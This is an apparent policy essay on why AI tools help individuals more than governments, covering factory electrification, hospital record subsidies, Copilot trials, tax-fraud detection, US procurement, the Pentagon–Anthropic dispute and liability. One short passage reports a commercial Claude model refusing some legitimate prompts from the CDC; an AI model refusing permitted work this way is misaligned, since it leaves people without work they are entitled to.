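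*Unit drive* gave each machine its own motor. It often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its machine's peak load, and it usually cost somewhat more to install. The benefit came from removing the shafts, which let managers arrange machines in the order that work passed through them, run cranes overhead and light the floor properly. The US Government Printing Office, which adopted motors for much the same reasons as any other large printer, found room for forty more presses in the same building. F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor who collected manufacturers' reports, said in 1901 that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. Those reports came from enthusiasts, and firms that gained little probably had less reason to send one.

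Unit drive became the usual method only in the 1920s. Electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909, 53 per cent in 1919 and 78 per cent in 1929. David attributed much of the delay to "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants", as quoted in Faster, Please's *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Old mills with working engines still made money, and unit drive paid off best in new single-storey buildings.

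Machine tools also had to change. Most came with pulleys for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their products for individual motors. Electricity had to become cheap and easy to buy. Manufacturers generated most of their own in 1909, but by 1919 they bought 57 per cent of their electricity from utilities, whose prices had fallen. Devine notes that utilities had more success selling to firms building new premises, including small firms that could never have afforded a power plant, than to firms that already owned generators. From 1905, Detroit Edison offered to lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering work for free.

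The eventual gain was large. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that in American manufacturing, output relative to inputs of labour and capital grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which points to a common cause. By Devine's figures, output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about 50 per cent in a decade. Economists now call this pattern of a slump and a late rise a productivity J-curve.

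Higher wages also gave firms good reason to reorganise work, whatever drove their machines. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than ten years before. David and Wright attribute the gains to electrification and higher wages together, so the factory example cannot show how much redesign around a new technology achieves by itself.

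### Paying hospitals to adopt

Governments can also speed up adoption by paying for it. The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009 offered American hospitals and doctors money for adopting electronic health records and using them in specified ways. The share of hospitals with them rose from 9.4 per cent in 2008 to 83.8 per cent in 2015, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*.

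Some of that rise would have happened anyway. Certain hospitals did not qualify for the payments, including psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, so researchers could compare the two groups. Julia Adler-Milstein and a Harvard colleague followed 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals from 2008 to 2015, as described in the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017). Healthcare Dive gives the annual gains in adoption:

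| | Before the payments | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | +11.0 |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | +3.2 |

The difference between the two changes, about 8 percentage points a year, is the estimated effect of the payments. The estimate is right only if adoption would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the payments, which is open to doubt. Wolf, Harvell and Jha, in *Hospitals Ineligible For Federal Meaningful-Use Incentives Have Dismally Low Rates Of Adoption*, found that ineligible hospitals were already far behind when only 12 per cent of ordinary short-stay hospitals had at least a basic system.

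*Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2014) estimates a smaller effect. Adoption among independent hospitals rose from 48 per cent in 2008 to 77 per cent in 2011. Without the Act, the paper estimates, it would have reached 67 per cent in 2011 and 77 per cent by 2013. On that estimate, the subsidy brought adoption forward by two years. It cost $48 million for each additional adoption because hospitals that would have adopted anyway could also claim the money. The study's starting figure is much higher than 9.4 per cent because the 9.4 per cent figure uses a narrow definition of a basic record system. The study also ends in 2011, the year the payments began, so it may miss much of their effect.

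The subsidy worked better on hospitals than on doctors' practices. Since 2008, use of electronic records has risen by 87 percentage points among hospitals and 61 among office-based physicians, according to *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care*, although the definition changed in 2014. Healthcare Dive reports that the researchers suggested hospitals were better placed to understand a complicated incentive scheme. Size can therefore speed up adoption when the obstacles are paperwork and money. The researchers also warned that hospitals still had trouble exchanging records and that the systems were hard to use.

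### What sets the order

Capital cost explains most of the cases that support Karpathy's claim. The first buyers of tabulators and computers were those with enough calculations to justify the price, and in 1890 or 1951 that often meant a government. The order of adoption changes when a supplier bears the fixed cost and sells the service in small amounts. Electric utilities did this for workshops that could not afford a generator. AI companies do it for anyone with a phone, although training a leading model still takes a lot of capital.

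Using a technology and redesigning work around it take different skills. Hollerith's machines needed trained operators, whereas a chatbot needs only ordinary language, which helps a person who has one letter to write. But easy-to-use software does not remove the work of redesign. Somebody had to work out where the lathes should stand once the line shafts had gone, and somebody in a benefits office would have to work out how claims should move through it.

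Individuals, firms and governments take different risks when they adopt a technology. A person who drafts an appeal with a chatbot bears most of the harm from a mistake and can stop using it the next day. A factory owner who scrapped a working power system risked the firm's money. A government office that uses AI in its decisions also puts claimants at risk, and they cannot take their case to a more cautious office.

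Compulsion and payment can drive adoption despite these obstacles. Social Security needed a wage record for each worker whether or not the machines were convenient. Under HITECH, hospitals that qualified for payments adopted electronic records faster than those that did not, although both groups could buy them.

DWP staff already have a free Copilot that takes little training to use, so capital cost and basic skill explain little of why the department has not redesigned PIP reconsiderations around AI. The bigger reasons are probably the risk to claimants and the cost of replacing a process that still works, as the old steam-driven mills did.

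## Why a tool that helps one person does less for an organisation

Copilot can redraft a DWP official's email in seconds, much as ChatGPT can draft a claimant's letter. But the letter is most of the claimant's task and only one of many steps in the department's work. Karpathy gives three explanations for why language models have so far done more for individuals than for organisations. He wrote when GPT-4o was the model most people used, and the stronger models and agents of 2026 have weakened some of his reasons more than others.

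### Karpathy's three explanations

Karpathy's first reason is that organisations already have expertise. The models he had in mind knew a fair amount about nearly every subject but were shallow and often wrong. An organisation employs specialists in many fields, so a model that drafts a contract clause makes it a little better at something it could already do. Most individuals are expert in one field at most, so the same model lets them read a legal document or write a small program when they would otherwise have had to pay someone or give up.

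The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) gives this some support. Neurodiverse staff were more likely than their colleagues to recommend Copilot, and a dyslexic official said it had made them more confident in writing reports. Legal and policy staff, whose work depends on context and exact wording, found it less useful.

Other evidence fits this explanation less well. Management consultants work among experts, yet AI raised the quality of their work by over 40 per cent in an experiment with more than 750 of them, cited in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025), though it lowered their performance on tasks beyond its abilities. Large firms are also well ahead of small ones in using AI, according to US Census Bureau figures. If a lack of experts were the main reason to use it, small firms should be keener, because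 a bakery, for example, has no legal department.

The word "shallow" is also less accurate than it was in 2025, which weakens Karpathy's first explanation. By late 2026 the strongest models work at expert level in much of programming and mathematics, and organisations can use that depth, since even a large department has to ration the time of its lawyers and analysts.

His second reason is that organisations face more constraints on each task: old software, links between systems, house style, security, privacy, regulation and legal risk. He doubted that anyone could fit all of this into a context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The margin for error is also smaller. Someone using a model for themselves can throw away a bad draft, but an employee could lose their job over one hallucination, a falsehood that a model presents as fact.

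Longer context windows and agents that search files have eased part of this problem. A model can now read a whole manual, but it still needs permission to open a case file. Lewis (2026) points out in *AI in government*, a Niskanen Center commentary, that agents can act only within their permissions, which in government depend on security rules, oversight by IT chiefs and legal accountability. Better search can even create work. Copilot uses each employee's own access rights, so it may turn up files the employee should never have been able to open, and the office then has to put its records in order. A more capable model also does little to remove the constraints imposed by purchasing rules and fear of blame.

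Karpathy's third explanation is inertia, by which he means culture, precedent, turf wars, slow communication and the effort of retraining a scattered workforce. Some staff in the Business and Trade pilot used Copilot less because their managers or colleagues were wary of it. Others confused it with Copilot Chat, a separate tool, and limited their use more than they needed to.

Inertia is hard to test as an explanation because it could account for almost any delay. It explains little about Britain's purchase of AI assistants, since the government gave Copilot to 20,000 staff less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. It may better explain why the work around the tool stayed the same.

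Karpathy expected large organisations to benefit more from AI once money could buy a much better model, because they could outspend everyone else. Bigger budgets have begun to buy more AI work, since AI companies charge by use for their strongest models and agents. A ministry's gain from the extra spending depends on how much of its process the models can speed up.

### The bottleneck arithmetic

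Suppose a process takes one unit of time, and AI makes a share p of it faster by a factor of s. The rest still takes 1 − p, while the faster part shrinks from p to p/s. The whole process speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the gain from speeding up one step depends on how much of the total time that step takes. Suppose drafting makes up 40 per cent of the time an office spends on a case, and AI makes drafting four times as fast. The other steps still take 0.6 of the original time and drafting now takes 0.1, so each case takes 0.7 of the original time and the office works 1.43 times as fast. A person whose whole task is to draft a letter works four times as fast.

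| Share of the process that AI speeds up | 4 times as fast | 40 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.43 | 1.64 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 100% | 4 | 40 | No limit |

A tool ten times as fast raises the first office's overall speedup only from 1.43 to 1.64. Doubling the share of the process that AI speeds up raises it to 2.5 with the existing tool. Reaching that larger share usually means redesigning the process, because the remaining steps are often approvals, transfers between offices and searches for records.

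Lewis gives the example of the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps federal employees' retirement records on paper underground in Boyers, Pennsylvania. An AI tool that extracted data from scanned files would barely shorten the total processing time, because staff would still have to fetch and handle the paper.

The formula leaves out any work that AI adds. If officials in the first office spent an extra 0.1 units checking the drafts, the total would rise to 0.8 and the gain would fall to 1.25.

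It can also understate the benefit to the public. Much of the time a PIP reconsideration takes is probably waiting, and the wait depends on how many cases officials can decide. An office that receives 105 cases a week and decides 100 has a backlog that grows by five a week. If a small saving in staff time raised its output to 110, the backlog would start to shrink. Saving even a few minutes a day could therefore shorten claimants' waits, as long as officials spend those minutes on cases.

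### Complementary investment and the J-curve

Before AI can take on more of a process, an organisation has to pay for the data, training, software and reorganisation that the technology needs, known as complementary investment. *Harnessing AI and data for tax administration* (Mittra, Siwale and colleagues, 2026) advises tax authorities to put data, skills and governance in place before they deploy AI. In Uganda, researchers found that sellers and buyers had reported different values for the same trade in 79 per cent of cases. The tax authority held both sets of returns but had not noticed. Senegal's tax administration set up a unit of six data scientists whose work included digitising returns that firms had filed by hand. Finland's tax administration trained more than 4,000 staff on a new system, then retired 70 old ones and saved €15–20 million in IT costs.

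Spending of this kind distorts productivity figures, as the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). New procedures, trained staff and reorganised work are assets, but national accounts mostly do not count them as output. Early on, people spend paid hours building these assets, so measured productivity falls below its true level. Later the assets help produce output that is counted, but the accounts leave them out of the inputs, so productivity appears to grow faster than it does.

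Suppose an office of 100 caseworkers decides 10,000 cases a year. For one year it takes ten of them off casework to clean up records, write new procedures and train the others. The remaining 90 decide 9,000 cases on the same payroll, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. If the new process later lets all 100 decide 12,000 cases a year, productivity will have risen by a third from its lowest point. That overstates the improvement, because part of the rise is a return on the year of preparation, which the figures did not count as output.

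The recovery starts roughly when the returns from past investment outgrow the new investment that the accounts miss. American factories waited about three decades for it after electrification. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson found that the effect was substantial for software and still under way. By their adjusted measure, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent above the official level.

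A dip doesn't guarantee a recovery, and anyone defending a failed project can say it has only reached the bottom of the J-curve. An organisation that buys licences and invests in nothing else has little reason to expect the dip or the later rise. Public offices have a particular reason to avoid the dip, because people waiting for a decision would bear much of it.

### Government trials of AI assistants

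In the largest British trial, twelve organisations, including DWP and the tax authority HMRC, gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 staff from 30 September to 31 December 2024. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82 per cent did not want to go back to working without it.

The 26 minutes come from a survey of 7,115 people near the end of the trial. They chose from ranges, such as "none or less than 5 minutes", and the analysts took the midpoint of each, with 60 minutes for the highest. There was no comparison group, and people who liked Copilot may well have been more likely to reply. If the licence holders who didn't answer had saved nothing, the average would have been about nine minutes, but that is too pessimistic, since about 80 per cent of licence holders used the tool each month.

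Even at face value, a saving of 26 minutes is about 6 per cent of a 7.4-hour working day. The formula gives the same saving for a fourfold speed-up of 8 per cent of the day's work, far below the 40 per cent in the example.

The Department for Business and Trade, which took part in the same trial, evaluated its own 1,000 licences more closely. About 70 per cent went to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff. Licence holders kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department received 300 usable diaries, 82 per cent of them from volunteers.

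The evaluators then made an unusual correction, counting time as a loss when someone did not use Copilot's output or did a task only because they had Copilot. This cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6, and on editing documents from 1.7 to 0.4. The saving on drafting fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3, while making images and scheduling meetings became net losses. Some of the new tasks may have been worth doing, but the correction shows how much of a reported saving can come from work that nobody needed before.

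The department also watched six people do short tasks with Copilot and five do them without it. An analyst scored the results without knowing which group had produced them.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
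| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Eleven people are too few for firm conclusions, and the models behind Copilot have improved since 2024. Still, the results for summaries show how a large gain on one task becomes a small gain across a whole job. Copilot users summarised reports 3.3 times as fast, but an official who spends a tenth of the week on summaries would save only about 7 per cent of their working time.

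Australia tried the same product with about 7,600 staff in the first half of 2024. Around 40 per cent of those surveyed for the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024) said they had moved time to higher-value work. Like the British figures, this is self-reported.

### Whether saved minutes became better service

Neither British evaluation measured how many cases officials decided, how long the public waited or how often decisions were wrong. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity, though it had collected little data on the question. Six colleagues without licences told the department they had noticed no improvement in the output of those who had them. Some users said they spent the time they saved on strategy or policy work. Others went to training sessions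 or took a walk at lunchtime, which does not reduce waiting times for the public.

If a hundred officials each save 26 minutes a day, together they save about 43 hours, nearly six people's work. But the time is spread in small pieces across a hundred diaries, so a manager can't move six people's worth of it to the appeals team without changing who does what.

In the multi-country survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, 79 per cent of users said AI had made them more productive at work, but only 29 per cent said it had increased what was expected of them. Staff may welcome the difference, but it suggests that few employers have turned the reported gains into higher targets. Employers could also use the gains to improve quality or reduce overtime.

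Savings are easier to trace when AI handles a step in the service itself. HMRC's digital assistant had 5.48 million interactions with taxpayers in 2024, and 62 per cent of them did not go on to a human adviser, according to Mittra and colleagues. Staff might otherwise have handled those interactions, but the figure does not show how many of the taxpayers got the right answer and how many gave up.

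### The bogus firms of Delhi

A tax study in India tracked an AI tool's effects through to the organisation's results. Under a value-added tax (VAT), a firm charges tax on its sales and subtracts the tax it has already paid on its purchases. Bogus firms exist only on paper and sell fake invoices, which genuine firms use to claim credit for tax that nobody paid. Mittra and colleagues put the loss in Delhi at roughly $300 million a year, a figure that Mahajan, Mittal and Reich (2018) trace to media reports.

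In *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained a machine-learning model on several years of tax returns to predict which firms were bogus. The model used the network of who sold to whom to detect circular trades and implausible profit margins. Inspectors then visited firms it had flagged, and the model proved accurate in the field as well as in simulations. Mittra and colleagues estimate that the bogus firms it found represented $15–40 million a year in potential revenue.

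The researchers left a randomly chosen group of firms out of the inspections to compare what happened with and without inspections. The inspections did not significantly increase the number of registrations the department cancelled or the amount of tax it recovered.

(The paper's abstract places the study only in "an Indian state". Mittra and colleagues say it was Delhi, where the researchers had earlier simulated their model on VAT returns. ICTD's *Improving state taxation capacity using administrative data*, a tax research centre's project page, describes plans to build the tool with the authorities in Punjab.)

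Barwahwala and colleagues blame selection bias and the friction of fitting the model into existing administrative systems. The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI* adds that the model learned from proxies that did not quite match violations the department could legally act on. As an example of the friction, Bullock and colleagues report that inspectors confirmed that firms did not exist, but the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for tracking and acting on the flags.

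Counting only correct flags would have hidden this. The International Growth Centre's *How can AI help detect non-compliance and improve tax enforcement?* reports that similar tools in India raised auditors' hit rate by 15 percentage points, but that gain may not have brought in any extra revenue. Mittra and colleagues describe the chance of convicting an evader as the product of three probabilities: that the authority selects the case, then detects the evasion, and then secures a conviction. AI can raise the first two. But if an office can process only 30 cancellations a month, finding 60 bogus firms instead of 30 will lengthen its backlog without increasing the number it cancels.

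What the authority does with a flag matters too. In Ecuador, the tax authority used machine learning to identify the clients of bogus firms and warned them of possible audits. Within three months they had paid $20.6 million in back taxes, an increase of 81 per cent. The clients were real businesses with money and a reason to settle, whereas a bogus firm often has no fixed address and can close and reopen under another name. Sending a warning letter also takes a tax office less work than a cancellation or an audit.

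Officials sometimes leave a model's advice unused for reasons other than process. In Senegal, tax officials were 18 percentage points less likely to carry out a full audit if an algorithm had chosen it than if an inspector had. But the audits that inspectors chose uncovered larger amounts of evasion, so the officials may have had good reason to trust their own lists.

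## Procurement, security approval and budgets

A person can open a ChatGPT account in a few minutes by accepting the supplier's terms. An office can't rebuild its work around an AI tool until it has found the money, bought the tool lawfully and cleared it for use with official data. In a US federal agency, some of these steps take longer than the time between one AI model and the next.

### One tool's route into an agency

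Suppose a claims office in the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) wants software that summarises the medical records behind a disability claim, a job much like that of a PIP official. The office starts by writing down what it needs. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which examined 13 purchases at four agencies, notes that companies also brought AI to agencies that had set out no requirement for it.

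If the tool needs new money, the office puts it in the department's budget request. Departments start planning about 18 months before the fiscal year starts on 1 October, and Congress then decides what to fund. When Congress misses that date, it usually funds agencies temporarily at the previous year's level, and they generally can't start new projects during that time.

Next the office chooses how to buy. It can run its own competition by publishing its requirements, scoring the offers and negotiating. A losing bidder can protest to GAO, which has 100 days to decide, and the agency usually has to put the contract on hold until then. The office can avoid much of this by ordering from a catalogue of suppliers whose prices the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer, has already negotiated. Some agencies can also sign "other transaction agreements", which fall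 outside the ordinary purchasing rules, to develop more advanced AI.

The tool then needs two security approvals. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks a cloud service against a standard list of controls, so that each agency doesn't have to repeat the work. An agency official then signs an *authority to operate*, accepting the remaining risk of using the service with the agency's data. Classified work also requires the supplier to hold a security clearance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, got its Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

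Privacy staff assess what the tool does with personal information. If the tool creates a new set of records about people, the agency has to publish a notice and allow 30 days for comment. The office can train its staff and start using the tool only after these steps, and this last stage can take the longest. VA began replacing its electronic health records in 2017 and first used the new system in October 2020. It paused the rollout in 2023 after complaints from veterans and clinicians, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2025).

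Public records rarely time every step for a single tool, so the durations below come from legal deadlines, official statements and separate cases.

| Step | Purpose | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Budget request | Congress controls spending | About 18 months from first planning to the start of the fiscal year |
| Competition | Fair treatment of bidders, good prices, less fraud | Varies; a protest can add 100 days |
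| FedRAMP | One security check that every agency can reuse | Once more than a year; about five weeks in mid-2025 for a finished application, by GSA's account |
| Authority to operate | A named official answers for the remaining risk | Varies by agency |
| Privacy review | People can find out what the agency holds on them | At least 30 days if there is a new set of records |
| Clearance for classified work | Protection of secrets | 18 months for Anthropic |
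| Rollout | Staff learn the tool and the agency fixes faults | Three years to the first site for VA's health records |

Adding up the rows would give a misleading total, because some steps overlap and few tools need all of them. An office that already has funding and orders an authorised product from GSA's catalogue might finish in a few months. An office that needs new money would wait about a year and a half before it could spend anything, and a competition among vendors could delay first use beyond two years.

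Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025, Claude 4 in May and the first Claude 4.5 model in September, or about one generation every four months. At that rate, four or five generations would appear during the 18-month budget cycle.

Officials told GAO that they buy AI as a continuing service, so a newer model can replace the one they tested, and the office is not necessarily left with an obsolete one. The written requirement goes out of date faster. An office that asked for a summariser in 2024 may by 2026 want an agent that also requests missing records, which probably means a new security decision and perhaps a new contract.

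### What the checks cost

The security and privacy checks exist because a VA employee who pastes a veteran's medical file into a chatbot puts the veteran's privacy at risk. Competition for contracts protects taxpayers, since without it an official could steer public money to a friend.

Besides causing delay, these protections can reduce the number of bidders in competitions meant to be open. Getting through FedRAMP can cost a supplier hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which a large company recovers easily but a start-up may not. The reviews also require technical expertise. Some officials told GAO that they had difficulty getting access to data scientists and other experts to evaluate proposals, and that AI costs were hard to understand.

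Skipping the step of fitting an AI system to an agency's work also causes problems. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners changed the arrangement to suit the agency's work. The episode was minor, but an agency that studies dangerous diseases was likely to ask questions that a consumer product is built to refuse.

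### How much money is left

In fiscal year 2025 the 24 largest US agencies planned to spend about $83 billion, or 79 per cent of their IT budgets, on operating and maintaining existing systems. That left roughly $22 billion for everything new, including AI. GAO's *Information Technology* (2016) put the share for operations and maintenance at about 75 per cent in fiscal 2015. It also found that spending on development and modernisation had fallen by $7.3 billion between fiscal 2010 and 2017.

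The 79 per cent spent on upkeep covers both legacy systems and modern software that works well, and an agency might well book an annual AI subscription there. Agencies therefore probably have more room for AI in their budgets than the figure suggests. The figure is often taken as the cost of legacy systems, but nobody knows that cost, because the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, does not require agencies to report which investments are legacy.

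The condition of the worst systems is better documented. GAO asked each of the 24 agencies to name the three systems it most needed to replace, scored the 69 they named and singled out 11, which were between 23 and 60 years old. Eight use outdated programming languages, and seven have known security weaknesses. Both Treasury systems run on COBOL and assembly code, which fewer and fewer programmers can maintain. Only three of the 11 had a complete replacement plan. Agencies had finished replacing three of the ten systems GAO singled out in 2019 by February 2025.

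British figures are also incomplete. A 2021 government report estimated that £2.3 billion of the £4.7 billion central government spent on IT in 2019 went on keeping outdated systems running. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, counted at least 228 legacy systems in departments in March 2024.

Old systems also hold back AI because a summariser is of little use if it can't read the files. VA has tried four times since 2001 to modernise its health records, and it abandoned the first three attempts because of problems with planning, cost and delay. A claims office there might get approval for an AI tool and still wait years for a reliable connection to the records it needs.

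Annual budgets also weaken agencies' incentive to save money. Lewis points out that budget rules often stop agencies from keeping what they save, and that spending deadlines push them to use up a project's full budget whatever it costs. She notes that when cloud computing became cheaper, the government's bills rarely fell to match. An agency that cut its costs with AI could lose the savings, so it can't count on them to pay for next year's AI, while a firm that saves money on call handling can immediately spend it on better software.

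Congress set up the Technology Modernization Fund to pay for IT upgrades outside this cycle. Agencies include an estimate of any savings in their applications. In a July 2026 audit, GAO found that agencies had awarded 154 of the fund's 177 contract actions competitively, covering $713.1 million, and had documented an authorised exception for each of the other 23. The fund is small compared with the $83 billion of annual upkeep.

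### Reforms since 2025

In April 2025 OMB issued two memoranda on AI. In M-25-21, on the use of AI, it told agencies to remove barriers to adoption, and it set minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about benefits. In M-25-22, on buying AI, it asked agencies to protect their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. The same month President Trump ordered an overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchasing, to remove most provisions not required by statute. As of GAO's April 2026 report, agencies were applying the new text through their own guidance, and formal rulemaking was still to come.

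GSA also began making government-wide deals at nominal prices. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to agencies for $1 for a year, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency. At that price an agency doesn't need to request money in its budget, and GSA has done most of the procurement work. Each agency still has to authorise the tool, review its effect on privacy and train people. The prices were introductory, so it is unclear what an agency will pay once its staff depend on the product.

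In March 2025 FedRAMP started a faster route called 20x, which replaces much of the written evidence with automated checks. The five-week figure in the table covers only GSA's review of a finished application. It leaves out the months a supplier may spend preparing one and the time the agency takes to grant its own authority to operate.

It's too early to say how much these changes have sped up adoption. The best-known sign of progress is that reported federal AI uses doubled between 2023 and 2024, before any of these changes. The 44 contracts and agreements that GAO analysed date from September 2018 to February 2025. GAO found one gap in how agencies were following M-25-22, under which they are expected to share lessons from AI purchases through an online repository run by GSA. Officials at GSA, VA, Defense and Homeland Security said they weren't ready to do so because their own policies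 did not require anyone to collect those lessons. All four agencies agreed to change this.

Britain's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, lets public bodies design their own multi-stage competitions instead of choosing from a fixed set of procedures. That could help when a product's abilities change during the competition. The EU's main procurement directives date from 2014, and the European Commission has committed to revising them. Neither reform changes security approval or the yearly budget.

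### The Pentagon and Anthropic

An agency can lose access to an AI tool even after buying it. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

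That autumn the department asked for a new contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for such work and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated AI. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened either to declare it a supply chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence contracts, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second treated it as indispensable.

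Anthropic refused. On 27 February the president told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth ordered the designation. Eight agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and GSA, ordered an end to their use of Claude, most of them within hours. GSA had announced its own deal with the company six months earlier.

The government's case is about control. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that a supplier that keeps a say over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. At a hearing in May, two of three appeal judges stressed how unpredictable AI models are, and one called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The department's lawyers came to argue mainly that Anthropic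 might one day deliver a sabotaged update. Any agency that buys AI as a continuing service accepts some form of that risk.

Lin, sitting in California, rejected the argument on 27 August. She found that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or switch it off, that its restrictions existed only on paper, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. She ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She also said that the department was free to choose another supplier. We think this point matters most for procurement, because a buyer that dislikes a supplier's terms can go elsewhere without declaring the supplier a threat.

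The dispute is unresolved because the department made the designation under two different laws. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

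The Pentagon's technology chief meanwhile said in June that about two-thirds of the transition away from Anthropic was complete, MeriTalk reported. In September the department expected to move its remaining classified work by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, citing the BBC, reports that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October, after missing an end-of-August target because the model was built into so many systems, including the Maven platform for sorting and analysing intelligence. OpenAI, Google and xAI have expanded their work with the department.

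Replacing one supplier therefore took the best-funded AI buyer in government about seven months, even though the president backed the order. A civilian agency with less money and fewer engineers would probably find it harder. Forethought warned in 2025 that agencies without expert staff or the means to compare products become vulnerable to their suppliers' influence. The Anthropic case shows that an agency also risks losing a tool that suits it because of a quarrel in another department.

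### Rules or habits

Lewis thinks the main barrier is the structures and habits of government, especially excessive risk management, rigid hierarchies and offices that don't work together. Forethought lists burdensome legal requirements among the causes, but also says staff have little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose if it fails. A contracting officer will rarely suffer for ordering an extra review but may have to explain a data leak after skipping one. Staff are also cautious because they fear being held responsible for a tool's errors.

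A good deal of evidence supports Lewis. The purchasing rules contained faster routes before the 2025 reforms, including catalogue orders and simplified procedures for commercial products. No law stopped the four agencies from writing down what they learned from buying AI. OMB could tell agencies to identify their legacy systems without a new statute, but in almost a decade it has not acted on GAO's recommendation to do so. Defense and civilian agencies also work under many of the same rules but have adopted AI at very different speeds, although Defense has more money and makes wider use of other transaction agreements.

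Habits explain budget delays less well. An official willing to take risks can choose a quicker form of contract, reuse another agency's security evidence and start with a small trial, but can't spend money that Congress has not appropriated or carry this year's savings into the next when the rules forbid it. Forethought's proposals include letting one agency's authorisation count in another and writing standard terms for AI contracts. These would make the cautious choice quicker and allow steady adoption, which is safer than a rush after a crisis. But a VA office with a willing contracting officer, an authorised product and no line in its budget would still have to wait for the new fiscal year in October.

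## Legal liability and the duty to explain decisions

An office that has the money, the contract and the security approval for an AI tool still needs officials who are willing to rely on it. That depends partly on who is liable when the tool makes a mistake, and on who has to explain the decision to the person affected.

### Who answers for a mistake

A claimant who submits an appeal drafted by a chatbot is responsible for its contents. If the chatbot invents a hospital appointment, the claimant may lose the appeal or have to repay money awarded on false information. The AI company's terms usually limit its liability to users for wrong answers. Courts hold professionals responsible too. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

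A firm can be liable for what its AI tells customers. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a bereaved passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$810. Firms can plan for such costs by buying insurance, raising prices or making a supplier share the loss.

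People can often get a public body to change a wrong decision, but compensation is harder to win. If a reconsideration fails, a PIP claimant can appeal to an independent tribunal, which can replace the decision but doesn't award damages for months of worry or missed rent. To get damages in English law, a claimant has to show more than an unlawful decision, such as negligence by a department that owed them a duty of care. American governments have *sovereign immunity*, so nobody can sue them for damages unless the government consents or a court finds an exception. *Qualified immunity* separately protects their officials unless they violate a clearly established right.

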